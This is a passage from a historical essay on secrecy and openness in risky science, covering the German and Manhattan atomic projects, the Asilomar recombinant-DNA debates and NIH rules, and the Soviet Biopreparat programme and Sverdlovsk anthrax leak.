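This explanation is still widely believed, according to *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, a summary from the physics publisher EPJ. Much of it goes back to Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, who blamed Bothe after the war. The historian Mark Walker warned against taking Heisenberg's account at face value. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) goes further and argues that Bothe was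 right about the graphite he had.

Their case rests on the wartime reports and on a modern simulation of Bothe's experiment. Both sides used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made all their graphite look worse than it was. Correcting the error gives the following figures for absorption, in millibarns, a unit that measures how readily a nucleus captures a neutron:

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
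|---|---|---|
| German graphite (Siemens) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Early American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| American graphite from purer coke (Speer) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| American graphite used to complete the first reactor (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

The German graphite was worse because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Heating did not remove the boron, so manufacturers had to start with coke that contained little of it. American physicists found such coke in Pennsylvania, and their government then took over a large company's graphite production. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

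German physicists also discovered the impurity themselves when Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged that the sample was impure but held that making purer carbon was impractical. If Park and colleagues are right, the lack of suitable material hindered the Germans more than not knowing Fermi's result. Publication in 1940 might still have led them to look for purer carbon earlier, while the army was more interested. But the claim that American secrecy prevented a German reactor is much weaker than it looked in 1976.

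Secrecy within Germany may have done as much harm to the German programme. The army sent reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding. Park and colleagues calculate that if he had known of it and had used the better scattering value he adopted later, he would have arrived at 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, close to the American project's figure of 4.9. American secrecy did similar harm to an ally, because the British also favoured heavy water, following French scientists who had fled to England.

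Germany's secrecy also made its enemies hurry. In 1942 the German army handed the uranium work to a civilian ministry because it had concluded that the work would not decide the war. The Americans did not know this, and in 1944 officials still worried that the Germans might be moving faster, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson. That November, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, left, but nearly everyone else stayed. Fear of a hidden rival explains some of the haste up to that point, but the project had other purposes by then and continued without that fear.

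### What the Soviet Union worked out

The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start one too. Bostrom describes this risk of concealment: censorship had protected the contents of the papers but had revealed that somebody thought them worth hiding.

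The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, concludes that it is unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself. Soviet interest also predated Flerov's inference. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had proposed military work on uranium in February 1941, based on research published mostly abroad.

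Spies probably mattered more. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on the report of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) explains that Moscow did nothing with it at first because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project only in September 1942, after further intelligence, including news of German work. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, also attributes the Kremlin's change of mind to secret reports that a weapon was closer than it had assumed.

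The Soviet project stayed small for three years. In May 1945 its leaders asked for about 400 more people for the main laboratory. Stalin made the project a crash programme only after the destruction of Hiroshima, which was public knowledge, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at the Los Alamos laboratory, had described the plutonium bomb in detail in June 1945, but Soviet scientists still had to check everything in case it was false. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists were good enough to have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly.

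American secrecy therefore did little to prevent a Soviet bomb. It may have delayed one, because open publication would have given Soviet physicists much of this information sooner, and they would not have suspected a trap. But secrecy also kept Congress uninformed. By the summer of 1945, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, knew far more about the American bomb than almost any member did.

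### Paying for the bomb without telling Congress

Under the constitution, the money for the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had to come from Congress. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that building a bomb would cost $400 million (the final cost was about $2 billion). Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, quotes his warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush also feared that the committee would take the bomb for science fiction. He suggested that Roosevelt ask for funds to spend at his own discretion.

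At first officials took money that Congress had given the Army Corps of Engineers for other work. By 1944 that money was no longer enough, so they asked a few congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production" and to discourage questions. Edmondson says only seven or eight legislators knew, and she found no sign in the record that anyone else challenged the item.

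The building sites were harder to hide. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under-Secretary of War Patterson (1945) warned his superior, Henry Stimson, that members of Congress were growing restless about a mysterious project with 120,000 workers. Patterson had already talked Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who investigated waste, out of visiting a site, but Engel was now threatening to demand an inquiry. At a meeting, Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know what the project was, but that eminent scientists and capable companies were behind it. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, and letting a few discreet legislators see the main plants.

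Engel eventually toured the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later claimed that the visitors were impressed enough to ask whether he needed more money, though Edmondson advises caution about Groves's recollections. If Groves was right, the project would probably have kept its funding even if more members of Congress had been briefed in confidence. Secrecy affected what Congress could ask about cost, safety and use more than it affected whether Congress funded the project.

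Bush had some reason to fear leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. Harry Truman was one of the people who talked. As a senator, he led a committee on wasteful military spending, and the War Department refused to let it visit the plutonium plant in Washington State. Truman still gathered roughly what the project was for and, Wellerstein notes, told a constituent.

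Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, leaving Truman to decide how to use a weapon he knew little about. Stimson gave him a full report on 25 April (Hamby, *Truman and the Bomb*). *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), prepared two days earlier, estimated that each bomb would have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Even after the report, Truman may have misunderstood the plan. He wrote in his journal in July 1945 that the target would be "a purely military one", although it was the city of Hiroshima. Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics that this entry led him to doubt that Truman had been properly briefed.

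### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

The project's most extreme risk threatened everyone in the world, but very few people knew about it. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not, because the air would radiate energy away too quickly.

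Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, took the question to Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe objected that nobody had calculated such a probability, since the physics ruled the disaster out. In either account, a few physicists decided how large the risk was and how much of it was acceptable.

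Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin completed the best-known written analysis in August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that energy losses would always exceed the gains, but they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. The analysis stayed secret until the 1970s.

The physicists were right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but expert groups of this kind can be badly wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A public review of the atmospheric question in 1942 would have revealed to Germany that American physicists took the bomb seriously. A confidential review would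 have avoided this, although most of the physicists qualified to do one already worked for the project. Rivalry explains why the Americans did not consult the public before the first test, but not why the calculation stayed secret for decades afterwards.

### Deciding without public discussion

Some insiders wanted to tell other governments about the bomb before anyone used it. Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 and urged them to approach the Soviet Union while there was still a chance of agreeing on controls. That September the two leaders privately rejected telling the world about the bomb to seek international control. Bush, who was not consulted, complained in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill about the project's future without the advice of the Americans who had studied it.

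In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by the German-born physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent Stimson a report on the same problem. Its members described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They argued that the United States could not prevent an arms race by keeping the science secret, because other countries would discover it within a few years. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control, so they proposed demonstrating the bomb in the desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of many countries. They also doubted that the American public would approve of their country being the first to use such a weapon on civilians if the public knew its effects.

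Nobody outside the project could test that claim about public opinion, because the report was secret. Krepon (2011) notes that Stimson and his advisers, Oppenheimer among them, found its recommendations unpersuasive. The scientific panel that advised them, which also included Fermi and Compton, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. But the panel recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting suggestions for cooperation.

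At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman casually mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new and exceptionally destructive bomb. American officials watching from across the room were unsure whether Stalin had understood, according to The History Reader's *How Much Did Stalin Know?*. Stalin already knew about the project through the spy Klaus Fuchs. The secrecy therefore gave the Americans little advantage over him, and by telling him so late and so vaguely, they lost the credit they might have gained by being open.

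Because the bomb was secret, almost no one without a role in building it could take part in the argument over whether to use it. Public debate might not have saved Hiroshima, because Americans were fighting a brutal war and had largely accepted the firebombing of Japanese cities.

### The Smyth Report and the return of secrecy

The American government then released a surprising amount of information. *The Manhattan Project and public communication* (2026) recounts that, within three days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a report by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth on the project's science and administration. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens could make wise decisions about national policy only if they were informed. The report also showed project scientists what they could now discuss and what they still had to keep secret.

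*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report) mentioned the carbon measurements of 1940, which Pegram had asked Fermi to keep secret. Soviet scientists used the report when choosing between methods, but they already had better information from Fuchs. The most important fact, that a bomb would work, had been public since Hiroshima. Stimson pointed out in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* that scientists in many countries had known the basic physics before the war. The Smyth Report probably revealed much more to the American public than to the Soviet government.

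The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a category called *restricted data*. This category covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data were secret from the moment somebody thought of them, even if that person had never worked for the government. Anyone who passed them on with intent to harm the United States could be sentenced to death.

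Rivalry with the Soviet Union partly explains why the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information so tightly. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, and legislators changed the title of its section on information from "dissemination" to "control". But earlier secrecy also distorted the law. The Act stopped the exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain, although Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1943 that the two countries would work together. Most of Congress had never heard of the promise, and Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act in the Senate, later said he would not have proposed it in that form if he had known.

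### Why the first plan for control failed

In March 1946 a group of advisers led by Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a plan for controlling the bomb. Oppenheimer did much of the technical thinking. The group rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors, an approach that later arms-control treaties relied on more heavily. They argued that if countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant was secretly helping to make bombs, and no country would trust the answer.

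The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and all the plants that could make material for bombs. Any such plant that the authority did not own would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would only need to look for those plants. In the assurance game, this would raise the chance of detecting a violation. It would also give other countries some warning, since a government that seized the authority's plants would still need time to build a weapon.

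Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added automatic punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. This had some logic, because detection deters nobody if the violator can block the penalty. But the Soviet Union was outnumbered in the United Nations and could expect the American side to control the verdict. The United States would also keep its bombs until the system was working. Soviet diplomats proposed instead that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss inspection later.

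Evidence from Soviet archives suggests that this failure was due mostly to rivalry, rather than to the wartime secrecy that the Franck committee had warned about. Stalin had learned through spies that his allies were hiding the bomb from him, and he suspected that international control was a way to make the American monopoly permanent. But Peierls concludes in The New York Review of Books that Stalin would have rejected the plan even without the clause on vetoes. He wanted his own bomb as soon as possible because he feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement. More openness about American intentions would not have removed that fear as long as only one side had the weapon.

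Soviet secrecy was also an obstacle. Inspectors searching for hidden plants would have needed to travel widely in a country that concealed much of its industry and its prison camps, and they would have found a weapons project still years behind the American one. The United Nations commission approved the American plan at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. Kurchatov's first reactor, moderated with graphite, had started up that month.

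## Recombinant DNA research, 1973 to 1982

Szilard had tried to limit the danger of fission by keeping results secret. In the 1970s molecular biologists instead published a warning about their own experiments before any government had rules for them. The experiments relied on enzymes that cut DNA at particular points and leave ends that stick to other DNA cut in the same way. A biologist could use these enzymes to join a gene from a frog or a virus to a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA. The biologist could then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which would copy the foreign gene as it multiplied.

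### From a summer course to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course in New York State that she planned to put DNA from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment after consulting other scientists. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives this account. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, during much of the controversy.

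Two years later Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had a simple way to join DNA from different sources. Boyer described it in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small scientific meeting in New Hampshire, although by one account Cohen had made him promise not to. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and they agreed to publish the request. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned in their draft of the request that some of the hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public.

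The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its own letter in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. The committee also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. It acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

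Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly recalled that his organisation stopped work too. Complete compliance would have been unlikely if each laboratory had decided on its own.

Publication probably helped to sustain the pause. Any biologist could read the Berg letter and see that Boyer and Cohen had signed it, even though they had much to gain by continuing. Joliot-Curie's group, by contrast, had heard of the 1939 fission pact from two refugees. Other scientists then made their own promises. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, sent colleagues hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop experiments he had already begun. Cheating also offered little reward, because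 scientists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publishing would have exposed the cheating.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. The organisers also admitted 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists could therefore argue in relative privacy for a few days, knowing that the public would soon read about it.

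The argument was bad-tempered. One working group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments by hazard. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had little such experience. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the pause without strict categories. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted *biological containment*, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. This gave the meeting a way to let research resume without relying entirely on physical barriers.

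On the third evening, lawyers described what could happen to scientists whose experiments hurt someone, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might write the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen complained that he had not seen the final wording. The day after the vote, an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

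### The NIH guidelines

The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They combined physical barriers with Brenner's weakened organisms. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the most dangerous germs. A P3 laboratory had restricted access and low air pressure to keep air from flowing out.

Biological containment had three levels. EK1 was the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which already survives poorly in the gut. EK2 strains had extra defects that made them even less likely to survive, and EK3 strains had also passed tests in animals. Researchers needed more containment for DNA that seemed more dangerous, but they could sometimes use less physical containment if they used more biological containment, or the reverse.

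These were precautions against a hazard that nobody had observed. In January 1977, Maxine Singer, one of the chairs of the 1973 meeting, told California legislators that countries were taking such measures without any demonstration that the experiments could produce hazardous organisms (*Testimony/California State Legislature*, 1977).

### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard University wanted to build a special laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After a local weekly newspaper ran an exposé, the City Council held two crowded hearings, the first on the day the NIH released its guidelines. In MIT's recording *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci asks the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room did not understand scientific abbreviations.

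At the second hearing, on 7 July 1976, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. Because the council used the NIH's own containment levels, it did not have to decide from scratch which experiments were dangerous. It also created a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members. He wrote in his report for the City of Cambridge (1976) that he rejected a panel of scientists because the experts were divided and he doubted he could find any without preconceived views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because each side would only try to win over the neutrals. He picked eight residents, including a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

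Sullivan gave the board's members the NIH guidelines and material from both sides. They could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. He also asked the universities to send the city's health commissioner the committees' minutes and invite him to their meetings. The board could ask whether a laboratory met a published standard, and who would check, without mastering molecular biology.

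The board recommended letting the research go ahead, and in February 1977 the council agreed. The council's rules followed the NIH guidelines with some additions, and barred experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory and EK2 bacteria, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. A new five-member committee would oversee all recombinant DNA work in the city. The affected experiments were delayed by about seven months, on top of the earlier worldwide pause.

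The Cambridge rules do not seem to have deterred companies. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation enabled Greater Boston's biotechnology industry, now the densest such cluster in the world. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies to the area anyway, but the rules plainly did not drive them all away.

### Work that the NIH could not see

The Cambridge committee covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, but the NIH could enforce its guidelines only by threatening to withhold funding. Other federal agencies agreed to follow the guidelines, but companies using their own money did not have to, and this gap remains today for some privately funded research on dangerous pathogens. Companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily, but those that did wanted the NIH to keep their plans confidential. Rivals might copy the plans, and in many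 countries an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent loses the right to one.

Government officials saw the difficulty too. In a *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, Latker, a patent lawyer at the federal health department, warned universities about a bill to regulate the research. He pointed out that it would give the government everyone's research plans, even for work without federal money.

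Stanford offered a partial substitute through its patent licences. It had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods, and Cohen told a symposium in 1976 that the university would require companies that licensed them to obey the NIH guidelines. But a licence is a clumsy way to enforce safety, since the university would have to find out about a violation and then be willing to give up a paying customer. Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, had conceded in 1974 that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists, not patent rights.

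### The uncertified plasmid at UCSF

The NIH did not reliably learn of violations by scientists it funded either. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, began cloning the rat insulin gene, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. He used a plasmid called pBR322, which the NIH's advisory committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) says that the UCSF scientists discovered the error on 4 February and kept working with the clones for another month. By other accounts they learned of it only on 1 March.

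William Rutter, who headed the department, discussed the matter with the NIH's deputy director, and Ullrich destroyed the clones on 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and the university announced its success in May. Neither the university nor the NIH told the public about the first attempt.

The secret came out partly through a rumour that a Californian laboratory had broken the rules. By the time a reporter telephoned Boyer, the rumour had grown into a story about a bacterial virus that nobody could kill. The university investigated. The secret also came out because other scientists had noticed how fast the published experiment had gone. *DNA Violations* (The Harvard Crimson, 1977) reported that the experiment was finished three weeks after the NIH certified the plasmid named in the paper, while a group at Harvard was taking far longer over similar work. The *disclosure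 lag*, the time between an event and the day outsiders learn of it, was at least six months.

No one was hurt, and the NIH certified pBR322 that July. By one account, pBR322 was safer than the plasmid that replaced it. The episode is worrying mainly because the laboratory treated the rules so casually. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory reported that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science at Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended entirely on scientists regulating themselves.

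Senators questioned Rutter and Boyer in public. Adlai Stevenson of Illinois warned them that they would be responsible if Congress imposed a law on their colleagues, but Congress never passed one.

### Why Congress passed no law and the NIH relaxed its rules

A law had looked likely earlier in 1977. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, told Senator Edward Kennedy's health subcommittee that there was "no reasonable alternative to regulation under law", according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Legislators expected the bill to cover industrial laboratories, which would have closed the largest gap in the guidelines.

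Legislation faced opposition from scientists who had signed the Berg letter and feared political control of research. Cohen in particular worked hard against it. Those who accepted some federal oversight disagreed about who should provide it. Kennedy proposed a national commission, but Fornell, a patent officer at the University of Minnesota, thought the existing health department would do the job better (*Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, 1977).

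The case for haste also weakened. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* might turn into a dangerous gut germ. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove. An animal gene that escaped in a bacterium would therefore usually fail to produce a working protein.

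The NIH debated looser rules at an open meeting in December 1977, which drew an overflow crowd (Carlson and Goldhaber, *Recombinant DNA*, 1977). It relaxed the guidelines substantially from the end of 1978. Johnson attributes the change to practical experience and to advice from specialists in infectious disease, whose field had been poorly represented at Asilomar. Yi gives more weight to commercial ambition and a political mood that favoured deregulation. Both probably mattered, but the scientific reasons were good, and Fredrickson notes that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared by 1991. This is reassuring about the technique, but it also means that nobody knows whether the guidelines would have contained a dangerous organism.

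### Who set the agenda

Hurlbut (2025) observes in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar became a model of how scientists can govern themselves, but its critics think the scientists controlled too much of the discussion. Berg had the final say over the invitations. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, but left him out after he proposed discussing eugenics and the control of research. An open letter from the activist group Science for the People, which asked for public participation and a longer pause, reached the participants, but they did not formally discuss it.

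David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, explicitly excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique in weapons. Limiting the agenda to accidents made it possible to reach an agreement in three and a half days. The 150 biologists probably could not have settled the ethics of altering people in that time, and they had no way to check what any government's weapons laboratories were doing. But excluding weapons mattered, because the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme in the same years.

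The defence is weaker for commercial interests, since some participants knew about them and kept quiet. Cohen signed Stanford's internal disclosure of the invention on 24 June 1974, a month before the publication of the Berg letter, which he also signed, and Stanford applied for the patent that November. Berg knew about the application before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. When Robert Helling, a co-author of Cohen's, asked him about the application at the meeting, Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen maintained that he would not profit personally and that the money should go to the university. If he had told his colleagues, they could have judged that for themselves and might have weighed his views on the rules differently.

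One reply to the charge of exclusion is that the Asilomar meeting did not settle the debate. Lawyers at the meeting had told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. Because the organisers published their conclusions and journalists reported the arguments, people who had not been invited could raise the subjects the organisers had avoided. The Cambridge board did not have to accept the scientists' definition of the problem. In March 1977, protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum carried a sign demanding "public debate before private profit".

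### Why openness cost so little

The biologists had several advantages over the nuclear physicists of 1939. Few laboratories could do the work yet, and most of the people whose agreement mattered fitted into the chapel where the Asilomar conference met. Many of them depended on the same funder, which paid for most of the conference and could turn its conclusions into conditions for grants. They were not at war, and they expected to publish their results anyway.

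Telling the public about the hazard also revealed little of military or commercial value at first. The Department of Defense reported in late 1976 that it was doing no recombinant DNA research. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the technique had no practical applications yet, although some were expected. In assurance game terms, a laboratory that raced ahead alone would have gained a few months' lead but angered its colleagues.

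Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and the company soon joined the race to make human insulin. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial gene instead. The strictest rules didn't apply to this work. That arguably didn't defeat their purpose, which was to guard against unknown fragments of DNA, because the chemists knew exactly what they had made. Bacteria carrying the artificial gene produced insulin in 1978, and Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. American regulators approved the drug in 1982. Unlike university biologists, who still had to publish their experiments to get credit for them, a company could sell insulin without telling anyone about the experiments that had gone wrong.

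## The Soviet biological and chemical weapons programmes

The Asilomar meeting of February 1975 did not cover weapons. A month later, a treaty banning biological weapons came into force. The Soviet Union was already breaking it, despite being one of its three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which governments began signing in April 1972, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons designed to spread them. The treaty does not list forbidden germs, so the ban covers agents that nobody has invented yet. But a flask of anthrax can be legal or illegal, depending on how much its owner has in total and what it is for.

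The convention has no standing body to check whether members comply. A small support unit in Geneva organises meetings, and since 1987 members have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but nobody verifies the declarations. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members that cheated were therefore unlikely to be caught and faced almost no penalty.

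Western governments accepted a treaty without inspectors partly because they thought the stakes were small. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and his officials doubted that such weapons were of much use to a country with nuclear weapons. A treaty can survive without inspectors if a country gains little by cheating, but Soviet leaders did not think the stakes were small.

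### Biopreparat

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that made real vaccines and other medicines as cover. Its hidden purpose was to develop weapons using the new genetics, as the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had urged the Soviet leadership to do. The army also kept its own biological laboratories.

Most of what outsiders know about Biopreparat's size comes from its deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), who moved to the United States. He said it employed more than 30,000 people at around 40 sites, and that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000. One institute south of Moscow worked on bacteria such as plague, and another in Siberia worked on viruses, including smallpox. Researchers tried to make bacteria that were resistant to antibiotics. Alibek's figures are one insider's estimates, but documents and other former employees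 have since confirmed the outline of his account.

Many of these scientists believed they were catching up with the United States. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he and his colleagues took Nixon's announcement for a trick. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret programme, though it is unclear how much difference the reports made. There was no American programme for the Soviet Union to find, but a suspicious government could take the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, and the BWC gave the United States no accepted way to prove that it had no programme.

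Alibek finally saw former American weapons sites for himself in December 1991, when he toured them with a Soviet delegation. He found old buildings that were plainly being used for other purposes. By his account, the military members of the delegation still wanted to report that the Americans had a programme.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million east of Moscow, began to die of anthrax. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. Soviet medical journals then attributed the outbreak to people eating meat from infected animals or handling sick livestock. American intelligence agencies suspected that the victims had inhaled spores from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

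The tainted-meat story was a believable lie because anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that spring. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the story in the United States. They described 96 human cases, 79 in the gut and 17 on the skin, and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had been trying to get independent scientists into Sverdlovsk, was in the audience. He and his colleagues thought the physicians had made a plausible case, but wanted more evidence.

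Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues did not get into Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) describes how the team reconstructed the epidemic without them. They had a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They also copied names from gravestones, read pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and asked survivors and relatives where each patient had been before falling ill.

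The researchers identified 77 patients and knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of them. They mapped where these 66 had probably spent their days in the first week of April and placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Another three worked elsewhere but lived in the strip.

The best clue to the date came from five men who fell ill although they lived and worked outside the area. They had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base next to the laboratory. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening, so they must have inhaled the spores during the day that week. Weather records from the city's airport showed that in the days before the first patient fell ill, the wind had blown along the strip only on that Monday. For the rest of April, fewer than 2% of the readings showed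 a wind from that direction. Six villages where animals had died lay on the same line, the farthest about 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

Bad meat could not have produced this pattern, and the autopsies independently indicated inhalation. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The usual explanation is a ventilation fault. Medical Xpress (2016) mentions a faulty filter, while *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of laboratory accidents, describes how someone removed a clogged filter and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours.

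The researchers counted 66 deaths. They removed three names from the official list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. Witnesses had spoken of about 105 deaths, and one published estimate reached a thousand. The physicians' figure of 64 was nearly right, although their explanation of the cause was false.

### What the false account cost

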